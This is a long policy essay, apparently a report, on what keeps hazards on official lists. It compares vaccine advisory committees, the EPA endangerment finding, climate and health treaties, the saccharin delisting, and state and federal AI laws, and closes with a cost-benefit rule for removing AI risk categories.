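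According to Groom Law Group's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, the order did not immediately change what insurers must cover. Congress tied coverage to ACIP's recommendations, and a president cannot replace them by declaring a different list. This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that giving advice legal consequences can protect it. The legal tie protects payment much better than public understanding, because parents now get different recommendations from the president and from the schedule that the court left in force.

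Four days later, Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that the secretary was recruiting for a second panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024. If one committee gives unwelcome advice or cannot meet, an official can often turn to another. ACIP is hard to replace this way only because the statutes name it.

### Why elected officials want to choose their advisers

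The government has a serious case for choosing its own advisers, because voters can remove a president but not a vaccine expert. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members whom Kennedy dismissed, and the health department said that without the dismissals the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. Deciding whether to recommend a vaccine also requires value judgments as well as science, about how much a small reduction in risk is worth and how far to leave the choice to parents.

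Courts are badly placed to take over that work. A government lawyer said of the medical groups, "What they want this court to do is supervise vaccine policy indefinitely", according to California Insider. Murphy discounted one member's research on vaccine safety partly because it consisted of two recent papers. Another judge might have counted them, and neither judge would clearly be wrong. Woodward and Zorn warn that the order could lead judges to check the qualifications of advisers throughout the government.

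The US Constitution also limits how independent an expert panel can be. A separate panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, rates services such as cancer screening, and insurers must cover those it rates highly. Congress told it to be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, but only because the health secretary can dismiss the task force's members at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. American law gives a political appointee more control over an expert panel the more the panel's advice binds other people.

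These arguments justify letting officials reject advice. They are a weaker defense of replacing every adviser at once and then presenting the new panel's votes as expert judgment. CDC's director could already reject the old committee's recommendations, and ACIP's procedures would have required the director to document the decision. The administration could have changed the policy that way and taken responsibility for it. Anyone who relied on the committee could then have seen that officials and experts disagreed.

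### Two reports on climate science

On July 29, 2025, EPA announced a proposal to repeal the endangerment finding, citing a contrarian review by the Climate Working Group. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had hand-picked the group's five members, who worked in private and published their review the same day. They argued that warming from carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe.

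The group failed on all five questions. Secretary Wright chose its members and its subject, his department paid for it, and no law required anyone to consult it or respond to it. Its five authors could still have been right, because dependence on a minister does not make a scientific argument false. But readers had no good way to tell whether Wright had chosen them for their expertise or for their conclusions.

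The National Academies were in a better position. They are private, nonprofit bodies that grew out of an organization Congress chartered in 1863, and they elect their own members. Federal agencies usually request and pay for their studies, but the Academies started and funded this review themselves. They published it in September 2025, five days before EPA stopped taking comments. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* found that EPA's 2009 conclusions had "stood the test of time" and that later evidence had strengthened them.

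The Academies' independence was also limited because they earn much of their income from federal contracts, so an administration that resents a report can hurt them later. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into the study before they had finished it, questioning its speed and motives. The speed was unusual, and a study that a scientific body starts to influence a pending decision will look less neutral than one an agency requested years before. But the Academies had little choice about the timing, since EPA would not have waited for a slower report.

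Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over the Climate Working Group under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Energy Department disbanded the working group in September 2025, and in January 2026 Judge William Young ruled that the department had violated the act. By then the working group's review had been public for six months. EPA issued the final repeal about two weeks after the ruling.

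Expert criticism probably helped persuade EPA to leave its scientific argument out of the final rule. The Academies' report, the many comments on the science and the FACA suit made that argument riskier to defend in court. But EPA gave its lack of authority as the reason, and it may have preferred a legal argument anyway because winning on it would have a more lasting effect.

Scientific advice therefore seems to have kept EPA from repealing the finding on scientific grounds, but it did not prevent repeal on others. The Clean Air Act requires EPA, in rules of this kind, to address relevant findings of the National Academy of Sciences and explain any important departure from the Academy's recommendations. But an agency that makes no new scientific finding can say it has not departed from any of them. Expert bodies can protect a hazard's official status only when the decision depends on scientific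 evidence, and officials who cannot justify repeal with that evidence will look for other grounds.

The advice still has some value after the repeal, because a later administration that wants to make a new finding can start from a recent, thorough review.

### How the AI panels compare

The bodies that assess AI differ greatly when compared on the same five questions. In the table, "outsiders" means people other than the officials a body advises.

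| Body | Do outsiders choose its members? | Do outsiders pay? | Does it choose its own questions? | Must officials consult it? | Does its advice have legal effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP | No | No | Partly | Yes, under the March ruling | Yes, once CDC adopts it |
| Climate Working Group | No | No | No | No | No |
| National Academies' 2025 study | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| International AI Safety Report | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
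| UN scientific panel on AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| US and UK AI institutes | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU scientific panel on AI | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |

The International AI Safety Report came out of the British government's 2023 summit. Britain chose its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and staffs it through the AI Security Institute. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026. An advisory panel with members from about 30 countries comments on drafts, but the writers decide the final text. That arrangement passed one test in 2026, when the United States declined to back the new edition and it was published anyway. The report depends much more on Britain, which could withdraw the staff and money if its government lost interest.

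Control over the text has not kept the report's list of hazards constant. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias and environmental damage. The 2026 edition focused on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and had no separate section on either. There are good reasons for a shorter report, and other researchers cover both subjects. But the American and British governments had already deprioritized both hazards, so a public rule for when to drop a topic would help readers.

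The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is harder for any one government to capture than ACIP, the US vaccine advisory committee, whose members the health secretary could replace alone. A government that disliked the UN panel would have to persuade most other governments to change it. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Secretary-General proposed the names after an open call for candidates. Members serve three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

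The panel's mandate is correspondingly modest. It covers only non-military uses of AI. Its annual reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and governments don't have to read them. Its budget is uncertain because the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it within the UN's existing resources.

The US and UK institutes are the least independent AI bodies in the table. They are government offices whose staff answer to a minister or department head, so both governments could rename them and change their priorities by announcement in 2025. FACA does not protect the US institute because it does not apply to groups made up entirely of federal employees. However, both institutes can use unreleased models and classified information, which outside panels usually cannot. They are likely to produce the best available findings on the hazards their governments want to study, but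 no findings on other hazards.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, or designate it as carrying systemic risk, but it may also decide to do nothing. None of the other AI bodies discussed here can start a legal process in this way.

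The most independent AI panels have no legal power, and the one panel with some legal power is appointed by the institution it advises. *Braidwood* partly explains why the United States would find it hard to give a panel both independence and legal power. The decision still leaves room for a more limited design, in which officials keep the final say but must consult a panel and respond publicly to its advice.

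The Clean Air Act has used that design for decades. It requires EPA to have a scientific committee for its national air quality limits, with at least one member of the National Academy of Sciences, one physician and one person from a state air pollution agency. If EPA's proposal differs significantly from the committee's advice, the agency must explain why. The law did not stop EPA from dismissing every committee member in January 2025. But EPA cannot abolish the committee without Congress, and a court can check whether the agency explained why it departed from the committee's advice.

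No AI law or framework described here imposes a similar duty for its list of risks. NIST does not have to consult outside scientists before deleting misinformation from its risk framework, and the European Commission does not have to ask its own scientific panel before removing a use of AI from the high-risk list. Either institution could adopt such a rule, but it could later drop the rule unless legislators wrote it into law.

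## Protection by treaties, other governments and outside institutions

A president can dismiss an advisory committee or ask Congress to repeal a law, but has less power over a foreign government, an American state or a medical society. An outside commitment might therefore protect a hazard's official status by binding a government that wants to drop it, by giving that government more to lose, or by keeping the hazard recognized elsewhere. Treaties are the obvious way to bind a government, but a president can easily leave one, as the United States has shown since 2017.

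### Leaving the climate treaties

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without asking the Senate for approval. A country that joins cannot give notice of withdrawal for three years, and withdrawal takes effect one year after notice. The first Trump administration gave notice on the first day it could, in November 2019. The United States left on November 4, 2020, the day after President Trump lost the election, and President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office.

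When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year wait before the United States could give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement had run out again. He gave notice on January 27, and the country left exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025). The agreement's withdrawal clause had kept the United States in for almost all of his first term but only the first year of his second.

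Even while the United States was still a member, the Paris Agreement did little to hold it to its climate target. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In June 2017, more than three years before the American withdrawal took effect, Trump announced that his government would stop working toward the target.

The United States still belonged to the UN climate convention of 1992 when EPA withdrew its endangerment finding in February 2026. The Senate had consented to the convention unanimously, and its members agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, which is much the same hazard that the finding recognized. The convention requires members to have programs for limiting climate change but does not say how strict those programs must be, and American courts rarely enforce such a treaty unless Congress has passed a law to carry it out.

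The administration had announced on January 7, 2026 that it would leave the convention too, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. It notified the UN on February 27, and the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) gives the exit date as February 27, 2027.

Lawyers disagree about whether a president can leave a Senate-approved treaty without the Senate's consent. NRDC's *Quitting and Rejoining Global Climate Agreements* quotes Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, who denies that presidents have a general power to do so. The Supreme Court has never settled the question and may not get the chance, because anyone who sues must first show that the withdrawal injures them in particular. Legal scholars expect that to be difficult, according to E&E News' *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*.

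Rejoining the convention may be harder than leaving it. Only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether that would require another Senate vote. NRDC says it clearly would not, but Michael Gerrard, who teaches climate law at Columbia University, called the point unsettled in Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate*. Some experts believe the Senate's consent lapses once the country leaves, Scientific American reports. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that this would let one president "forever cancel the act of the Senate".

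If rejoining requires a new vote, 67 senators would have to agree, more than either party has held since the 1960s. The Senate's original approval was meant to strengthen the commitment, but in that case it might make the withdrawal harder to reverse.

### Leaving the World Health Organization

The constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO) has no exit clause. The WHO's principal legal officer said in an interview published by Michigan Public (2026) that the omission was "very deliberate", because the drafters believed that a universal organization would make the world safer. But when Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if the country gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for the current fiscal year (Jerving, 2026, *Can the US formally withdraw from WHO without paying its debts?*).

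Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization in July 2020, and Biden canceled the withdrawal before the one-year notice period ended. Trump restarted it on his first day back in office. The United States formally left on January 22, 2026, according to the US health department's fact sheet *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*.

The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) without paying what it owed. Jerving put the unpaid dues for 2024 and 2025 at $260 million. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the debt at $278 million, while Stobbe and Shastri (2026), in *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO*, put it at just over $130 million. WHO regards the withdrawal as incomplete until the United States pays. Its member countries planned to discuss whether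 the exit was valid at meetings in February and May 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US withdrawal from WHO unclear as planned exit date arrives*.

Whatever the members concluded, they could not make American officials attend meetings or send money. Congress had set a condition for leaving but had not assigned anyone to enforce it.

### Why the Montreal Protocol has lasted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Presidents of both parties have kept the United States in the treaty, and the withdrawals Trump announced in January 2026 did not include it.

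| Agreement | How the US joined | Terms for leaving | US withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | The president's acceptance, in 2016 and 2021 | Three years' membership, then a year's notice | November 2020 and January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | Ratification in 1992, with the Senate's consent | Three years' membership, then a year's notice | Due in February 2027 |
| WHO | Joint resolution of Congress, 1948 | A year's notice and payment of dues | January 2026, disputed by WHO |
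| Montreal Protocol | Ratification in 1988, with the Senate's consent | Four years under its limits, then a year's notice | None |

The protocol's exit terms are almost the same as those of the climate treaties, so they cannot explain why it lasted. The Senate's consent is not enough to explain it either, since the climate convention had that too. A treaty can also survive without the Senate's consent. The first Trump administration stayed in the Minamata Convention on mercury, which Obama had joined in 2013 without a Senate vote.

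Trade may be a better explanation. The Montreal Protocol restricts members' trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls, so a country that left could lose suppliers and export markets. The climate treaties have no such rule.

Industry support may also help protect a hazard's official status. DuPont, the largest producer of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it had substitutes to sell. Companies that invest in a substitute want their competitors to give up the old product as well. American manufacturers later supported limits on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the planet but do not harm the ozone layer. Trump signed a law to phase them down in December 2020, and the Senate approved the matching amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

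The ozone problem was also smaller because a limited number of companies made the chemicals responsible, whereas almost every business burns fossil fuels or buys from one that does. Congress had also written the phase-out into the Clean Air Act in 1990, so leaving the Montreal Protocol would not have ended the limits in the United States.

These differences occurred together, so one lasting treaty is not enough to tell which of them mattered most. Industry supported the treaty partly because it had substitutes, and that support made the trade rules easier to negotiate. No administration has tried to leave, so nobody knows whether the trade rules would deter one that wanted to. Separating the causes would require treaties that had either trade rules or industry support but not both, and a president who wanted to leave them.

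### Rival vaccine schedules

When CDC cut its list of routine childhood vaccinations in January 2026, doctors already had another list to use. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional society for children's doctors, has published vaccine advice since the 1930s and for decades coordinated it with CDC's. Its 2026 schedule still recommends routine vaccination against 18 diseases. According to YubaNet, more than 12 national medical societies, representing over a million clinicians, have endorsed the schedule.

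Two groups of states also issue their own vaccine recommendations, drawing on the advice of medical societies. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025, and several northeastern states set up a similar group.

These efforts preserved clinical advice, because a pediatrician in any state could keep following the academy's schedule. They also preserved some insurance coverage. California passed a law that lets its health department add to the vaccines that state-regulated insurers must pay for. AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, promised that its members would keep covering every vaccine ACIP had recommended as of September 1, 2025. That date was before ACIP's replacement members changed the advice on COVID-19 and hepatitis B vaccines.

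AHIP's promise is voluntary and runs only to the end of 2026. State insurance laws do not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical bills directly, and these employers cover most Americans with job-based insurance. States and medical societies cannot add a vaccine to the list that the federal government buys for low-income children, though a state could buy the doses with its own money. The academy and the states also depend on the CDC for much of the national data on outbreaks and side effects.

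It is hard to tell how much the rival schedules achieved on their own, because Judge Murphy suspended CDC's new schedule after ten weeks. The academy may have done more to preserve the old advice as lead plaintiff in that case than by publishing its own schedule. It also had to defend its funding after the health department canceled nearly $12 million in grants to it in December 2025. A federal judge ordered the money restored the next month.

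An outside list has more force when a law refers to it. Under Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, the state must list chemicals that the International Agency for Research on Cancer, a part of WHO, has identified as causing cancer. The American exit from WHO does not change that duty. But a state that relies on an outside list also adopts any mistakes in it. In 2017 California used this route to list the weedkiller glyphosate, although EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the state could not make sellers print a cancer warning, because most regulators did not share the international agency's view.

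### When investment protects a rule

A government may also keep a rule because people at home have come to depend on it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them, the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that reforms last when firms and beneficiaries have invested in them and reorganized around them. After Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, for example, airlines rebuilt their networks, new competitors entered the market, and Congress closed the agency that had run the old system. Few people then wanted to bring back the old system or could have done so. The tax reform of 1986, which removed many special tax breaks, gave no group a comparable stake, and Congress gradually added new breaks.

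Manufacturers and suppliers had invested heavily in complying with the vehicle emission standards, so Patashnik's argument seems like it should apply, but only some companies behaved as it predicts. Tesla asked EPA to keep the endangerment finding, and the electric vehicle industry sued over the repeal. The main carmakers' association, however, opposed suspending the repeal during the case. Carmakers had also split in Trump's first term, when Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to exceed the weakened federal standards, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the administration in court.

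A company's reason to defend a rule depends less on how much it has invested than on whether that investment would lose value if the rule were repealed. Tesla earned about $2.8 billion in 2024 by selling regulatory credits, in the United States and abroad, to carmakers whose vehicles fell short of the standards, so it loses income when a standard disappears. A company that earns most of its profit from gasoline pickups can gain from repeal however much it has spent on compliance. A company also has little reason to defend a rule after writing off the investment that the rule encouraged. In December 2025, Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges as it cut back its plans for electric vehicles.

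Power companies had the opposite incentive. By 2018 they had spent more than $18 billion to meet the limits on mercury and other toxic emissions, and they asked the first Trump administration to leave those limits in place. They had already installed the equipment, and many were recovering its cost through customers' rates. Regulators might have questioned those charges if the equipment was no longer required. EPA kept the limits, but the companies' investment was probably only part of the reason, because the 2008 court ruling on delisting power plants also made the limits harder to remove.

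Patashnik's argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Investment helps protect a rule when investors need the rule to earn their money back.

Few companies yet have that kind of stake in an AI risk category. A developer that tests its models for dangerous capabilities would save money if testing were no longer required. Independent auditors might develop a stake, since Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. California will soon certify evaluators who work with the leading developers, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Firms that depend on audit fees would lobby to keep the audits, including any that had stopped being useful.

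### Europe's convention and Europe's market

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty requires governments to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had 21 signatories by June 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed in September 2024, under President Biden.

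Signing a treaty commits a country to very little until it ratifies. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three member countries still have to ratify.

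Even once in force, the treaty would be easier to leave than the climate treaties. A country can withdraw at any time, on roughly three months' notice. It can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to them, whereas Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will meet its obligations regarding companies mainly through its AI Act. If EU legislators weakened that law, they would also weaken the treaty's main effect in Europe, although opponents could cite the treaty to argue against going too far.

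The EU's AI Act constrains American developers more than the treaty does. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and the European Commission can fine violators up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Developers usually evaluate a model once, before releasing it anywhere, so the cheapest way to comply may be to run the same tests for every market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards through companies' own choices the "Brussels effect".

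OpenAI's continuing duty to assess harmful manipulation is one example of outside protection. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but the EU AI Act still requires it to assess systemic risks.

European rules can keep a hazard on a developer's list, but this protection has limits. A company can delay a product in Europe or sell a different version there, as technology companies have done before. American officials have no right to see the full risk assessments that European officials see. The protection also lasts only as long as European governments support it. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and the EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

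### One law against many

A president cannot order American states or foreign governments to repeal a law. But Congress can override, or preempt, state law, so states lack the main protection that foreign governments have.

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill with the ban in it, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out. Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, says the ban would have erased the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois before they took effect. None of the three had become law when the Senate voted, so the vote preserved the states' ability to recognize AI risks in these laws later.

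The White House next tried to add a ban to a defense bill. After that failed, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement saying that laws like Colorado's conflict with federal rules and have no effect where they do. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

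An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but threats can still discourage states from passing one. Virginia's legislators held back on AI bills partly because of the threat to broadband funding, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI. The Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure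 was probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already delayed the law in 2025 after businesses complained that it was unworkable.

Only Congress can stop state AI laws outright, and states have kept passing them, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

A single national law could make protections against AI risks easier to reverse. Repealing the California, New York and Illinois laws separately would take votes in three legislatures, but Congress could override all three with one statute. Supporters of a national law have reasonable arguments: companies prefer one set of rules to fifty, and differing state rules might slow innovation. Opponents answer that experiments by the states are more valuable than uniformity when a technology is changing fast, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

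Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the three states has a 20 percent chance of repealing its law within ten years, and that the states decide independently. The chance that all three laws disappear is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that Congress overrides them all, the chance of losing all three rises to 10.7 percent. If seven more states passed similar laws, the chance of losing every law would fall only to about 10 percent, because the extra laws don't make Congress less likely to act.

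Other AI lists that look separate also depend on a shared decision.

| Lists | A decision that could weaken or remove both or all | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|
| The NIST framework and its companion on generative AI | An instruction to delete a subject from both | The White House |
| The California, New York and Illinois laws | A statute overriding state rules for AI developers | Congress, normally with the president |
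| The EU code of practice and the EU's application of the Council of Europe treaty | An amendment to the AI Act | EU legislators |
| Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code, on manipulation | None | The company controls one and the European Commission the other |

Congress can preempt state hazard lists and still keep a hazard on the record by replacing them with a federal list. The 2025 ban offered no replacement. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal rules with three years of preemption. The draft could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would turn the states' minimum into "a federal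 ceiling".

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would set national requirements for assessing catastrophic risks and bar states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws and protect children. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that several AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

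The November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, changed the bill's prospects and its wording. On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, early in 2027. Democrats may hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

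President Trump could still veto the bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favor lighter regulation, while Hashim thinks the election losses might persuade Trump to sign a stronger bill. Congress has so far not preempted the three state laws.

A federal minimum would protect the listed hazards better than either a ban on state laws or the state laws alone. If Congress later repealed only the federal requirements, the stricter state laws would remain, and if a state repealed its own law, the federal minimum would still apply there. The drafting would matter a great deal, because someone has to decide which of two laws is "more protective" when, for example, one requires more audits and the other covers more kinds of harm. A later Congress could also turn the minimum into a maximum by changing the clause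 that allows stricter state laws.

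## How hard it should be to remove a hazard from an official list

Rules that make it hard to remove a real hazard from a list make it just as hard to remove a false one. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, a substance stays on the list of hazardous pollutants when the data are insufficient. That protects people if the substance is dangerous and wastes money if it is not. The US government's list of cancer-causing substances included one false hazard, the sweetener saccharin, for 19 years.

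### Why saccharin came off the cancer list

In 1977, after a Canadian study confirmed earlier findings that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals, the FDA proposed to ban it from food and diet drinks. The public objected. Congress blocked any ban for two years, required a warning label instead, and later extended the delay several times. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which publishes the federal *Report on Carcinogens*, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated to be a human carcinogen". The NTP based the listing on bladder tumors in rats, especially males, that had eaten large amounts of sodium saccharin.

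*Evidence on the Carcinogenicity of Sodium Saccharin* (Krowech, Faust and colleagues, 2002), a review for California's environmental agency, describes what scientists learned afterward. According to the leading explanation, high doses of saccharin cause a calcium phosphate precipitate to form in a rat's urine. The precipitate injures the bladder lining, the cells multiply to repair it, and tumors can follow. Human urine has a different composition, so NTP did not expect the same process in people. More than 20 studies had also compared sweetener use in people with and without bladder cancer. Two of the largest and best found small increases in risk, but in different groups, which suggests chance or faulty memory more than a real effect.

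In 1996 the Calorie Control Council, an industry association, asked NTP to remove saccharin. Two committees of government scientists voted 7 to 3 and 6 to 2 in favor. A panel of outside scientists voted 4 to 3 against. After considering the votes and the public comments, NTP's director removed saccharin in 2000.

The outside panel's majority had prominent supporters, including Michael Jacobson, director of the Center for Science in the Public Interest. In the group's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, he argued that the best human study had linked artificial sweeteners to bladder cancer, and warned that delisting would set a precedent for other chemicals shown to cause cancer in animals but not in humans. Krowech and colleagues conceded two years later that nobody had fully established how the rat tumors arise, and that few researchers had studied exposure in infancy, when rats are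 most vulnerable.

Later evidence supports the removal. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed research up to February 2024 in *Re-evaluation of saccharin and its sodium, potassium and calcium salts (E 954)*, which reports that scientists agree the tumors are specific to male rats. EFSA also raised the daily amount it considers safe.

This delisting was based on a change in the evidence. NTP published its reasons, and its criteria let reviewers use findings about how a chemical causes tumors either to list it or to leave it off. The same outside panel also met in public in October 1997 to consider additions, including tobacco smoke, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *New Scientific Review of Saccharin to Be Discussed* (1997). But if the panel's vote had been binding, saccharin would have stayed on the list. The request came from an industry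 that stood to profit, which was a good reason to check its evidence but not to ignore it.

### How common such mistakes are

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted only four as false alarms, including saccharin. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

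These results are a good reason to doubt claims of false alarms, but they do not show how many entries on official lists are wrong. Hansen and Tickner started with alleged false alarms rather than a sample of listed hazards. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence that the suspected risk did not exist, so a hazard that was 60 percent likely to be imaginary would not count. They also excluded lists that impose no duties, so a mistaken entry in a voluntary AI framework would not count either.

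Another of the four cases shows the harm a false alarm can do. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey, President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. The campaign led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. One member of ACIP, the vaccine committee, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the minutes show little discussion of the idea.

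In a voluntary AI framework, the main harm of a wrong category is that it diverts attention from other hazards. A company with ten people testing its models can test for only so many hazards, and it will spend some of their time on a category that looks official, whether or not the category warrants it.

AI risk categories can also become outdated even if they were right when written. A list written for systems that produce text may miss what can go wrong when a system sends payments or changes files. If the old wording is very hard to change, companies may keep running tests designed for products they no longer sell.

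### Should one legislature bind the next?

Voters should also be able to change policy. American courts have long held that one legislature cannot prevent a later one from repealing its laws. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue for abandoning that rule. They imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or that requirement. They see nothing special about such a law, since Congress already passes laws that expire on a set date, which also control what happens under later legislatures. A government that can make a lasting promise may also benefit, for example by borrowing more cheaply.

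Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that a bare majority could use this power to protect its own preferences and in effect amend the Constitution. They would generally require the same supermajority to pass a protected law as to repeal it, because a law that needs broad support to pass is likely to be better. Sterk (2003) objects that entrenchment lets interest groups lock in favors, and that Posner and Vermeule never settle whether courts should enforce it.

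The symmetry principle suits lists of hazards well. If an agency can add a category by announcement, it is hard to justify requiring a two-thirds vote to remove it. By the same principle, removing a category that went through public drafts and expert review should take more than a deletion order.

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) gives a different reason for some stability, which is that changing a law costs money even for people who want the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people each gain $10 from a new policy, 40 people each lose $10, and all 100 must spend $3 to adapt. The majority gains 60 × $7, or $420, and the minority loses 40 × $13, or $520. The majority would vote for the change although the group as a whole loses $100. Gilbert adds that the case for entrenchment is weaker when a small change costs as much to adapt to as a large one, because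 outdated laws then need a thorough revision and entrenchment encourages small ones. This may often be true of AI lists, because a company has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures for any new edition.

The objection that strict removal tests are undemocratic is much weaker when a statute sets the test, as for air pollutants. Congress can repeal that test by passing an ordinary law, and winning an election does not give a president the power to repeal it alone. The objection is stronger for AI categories that no legislature adopted, such as those on NIST's list, because an elected president has a better claim to revise that list than NIST has to keep it.

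Even a two-thirds rule would have loopholes. Posner and Vermeule suggest that a later legislature could redefine "bicycle", fine police officers who ticket cyclists, or reopen the park as a "recreational area". They answer that judges routinely deal with evasion of ordinary laws. Judges do handle redefinitions, but they have had much less success with measures such as leaving avoided deaths out of a cost-benefit analysis. Supermajority rules for AI lists would therefore have all the drawbacks of rigidity but provide only part of the protection.

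### A simple rule for removal

Whatever the voting rule, someone has to decide whether a category is worth keeping. A simple rule is to remove it when

*P* × *L* < *C*

where *P* is the probability that the hazard is real, *L* is the loss from ignoring it if it is, and *C* is the cost of keeping the category. *L* should include only harm that the listing would prevent. *C* should include the value of other work that people would have done instead. All the figures below are invented and cover ten years.

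| | Modest harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Chatbots misstate shops' return policies | An AI model helps someone start an epidemic |
| Probability that the hazard is real (*P*) | 20% | 1% |
| Loss from ignoring it, if real (*L*) | $10 million | $50 billion |
| Expected loss (*P* × *L*) | $2 million | $500 million |
| Cost of keeping the category (*C*) | $3 million | $100 million |
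| Decision | Remove | Keep |
| Probability at which the decision changes (*C* ÷ *L*) | 30% | 0.2% |

The catastrophic category stays although its hazard is much less likely to be real and costs far more to keep listed.

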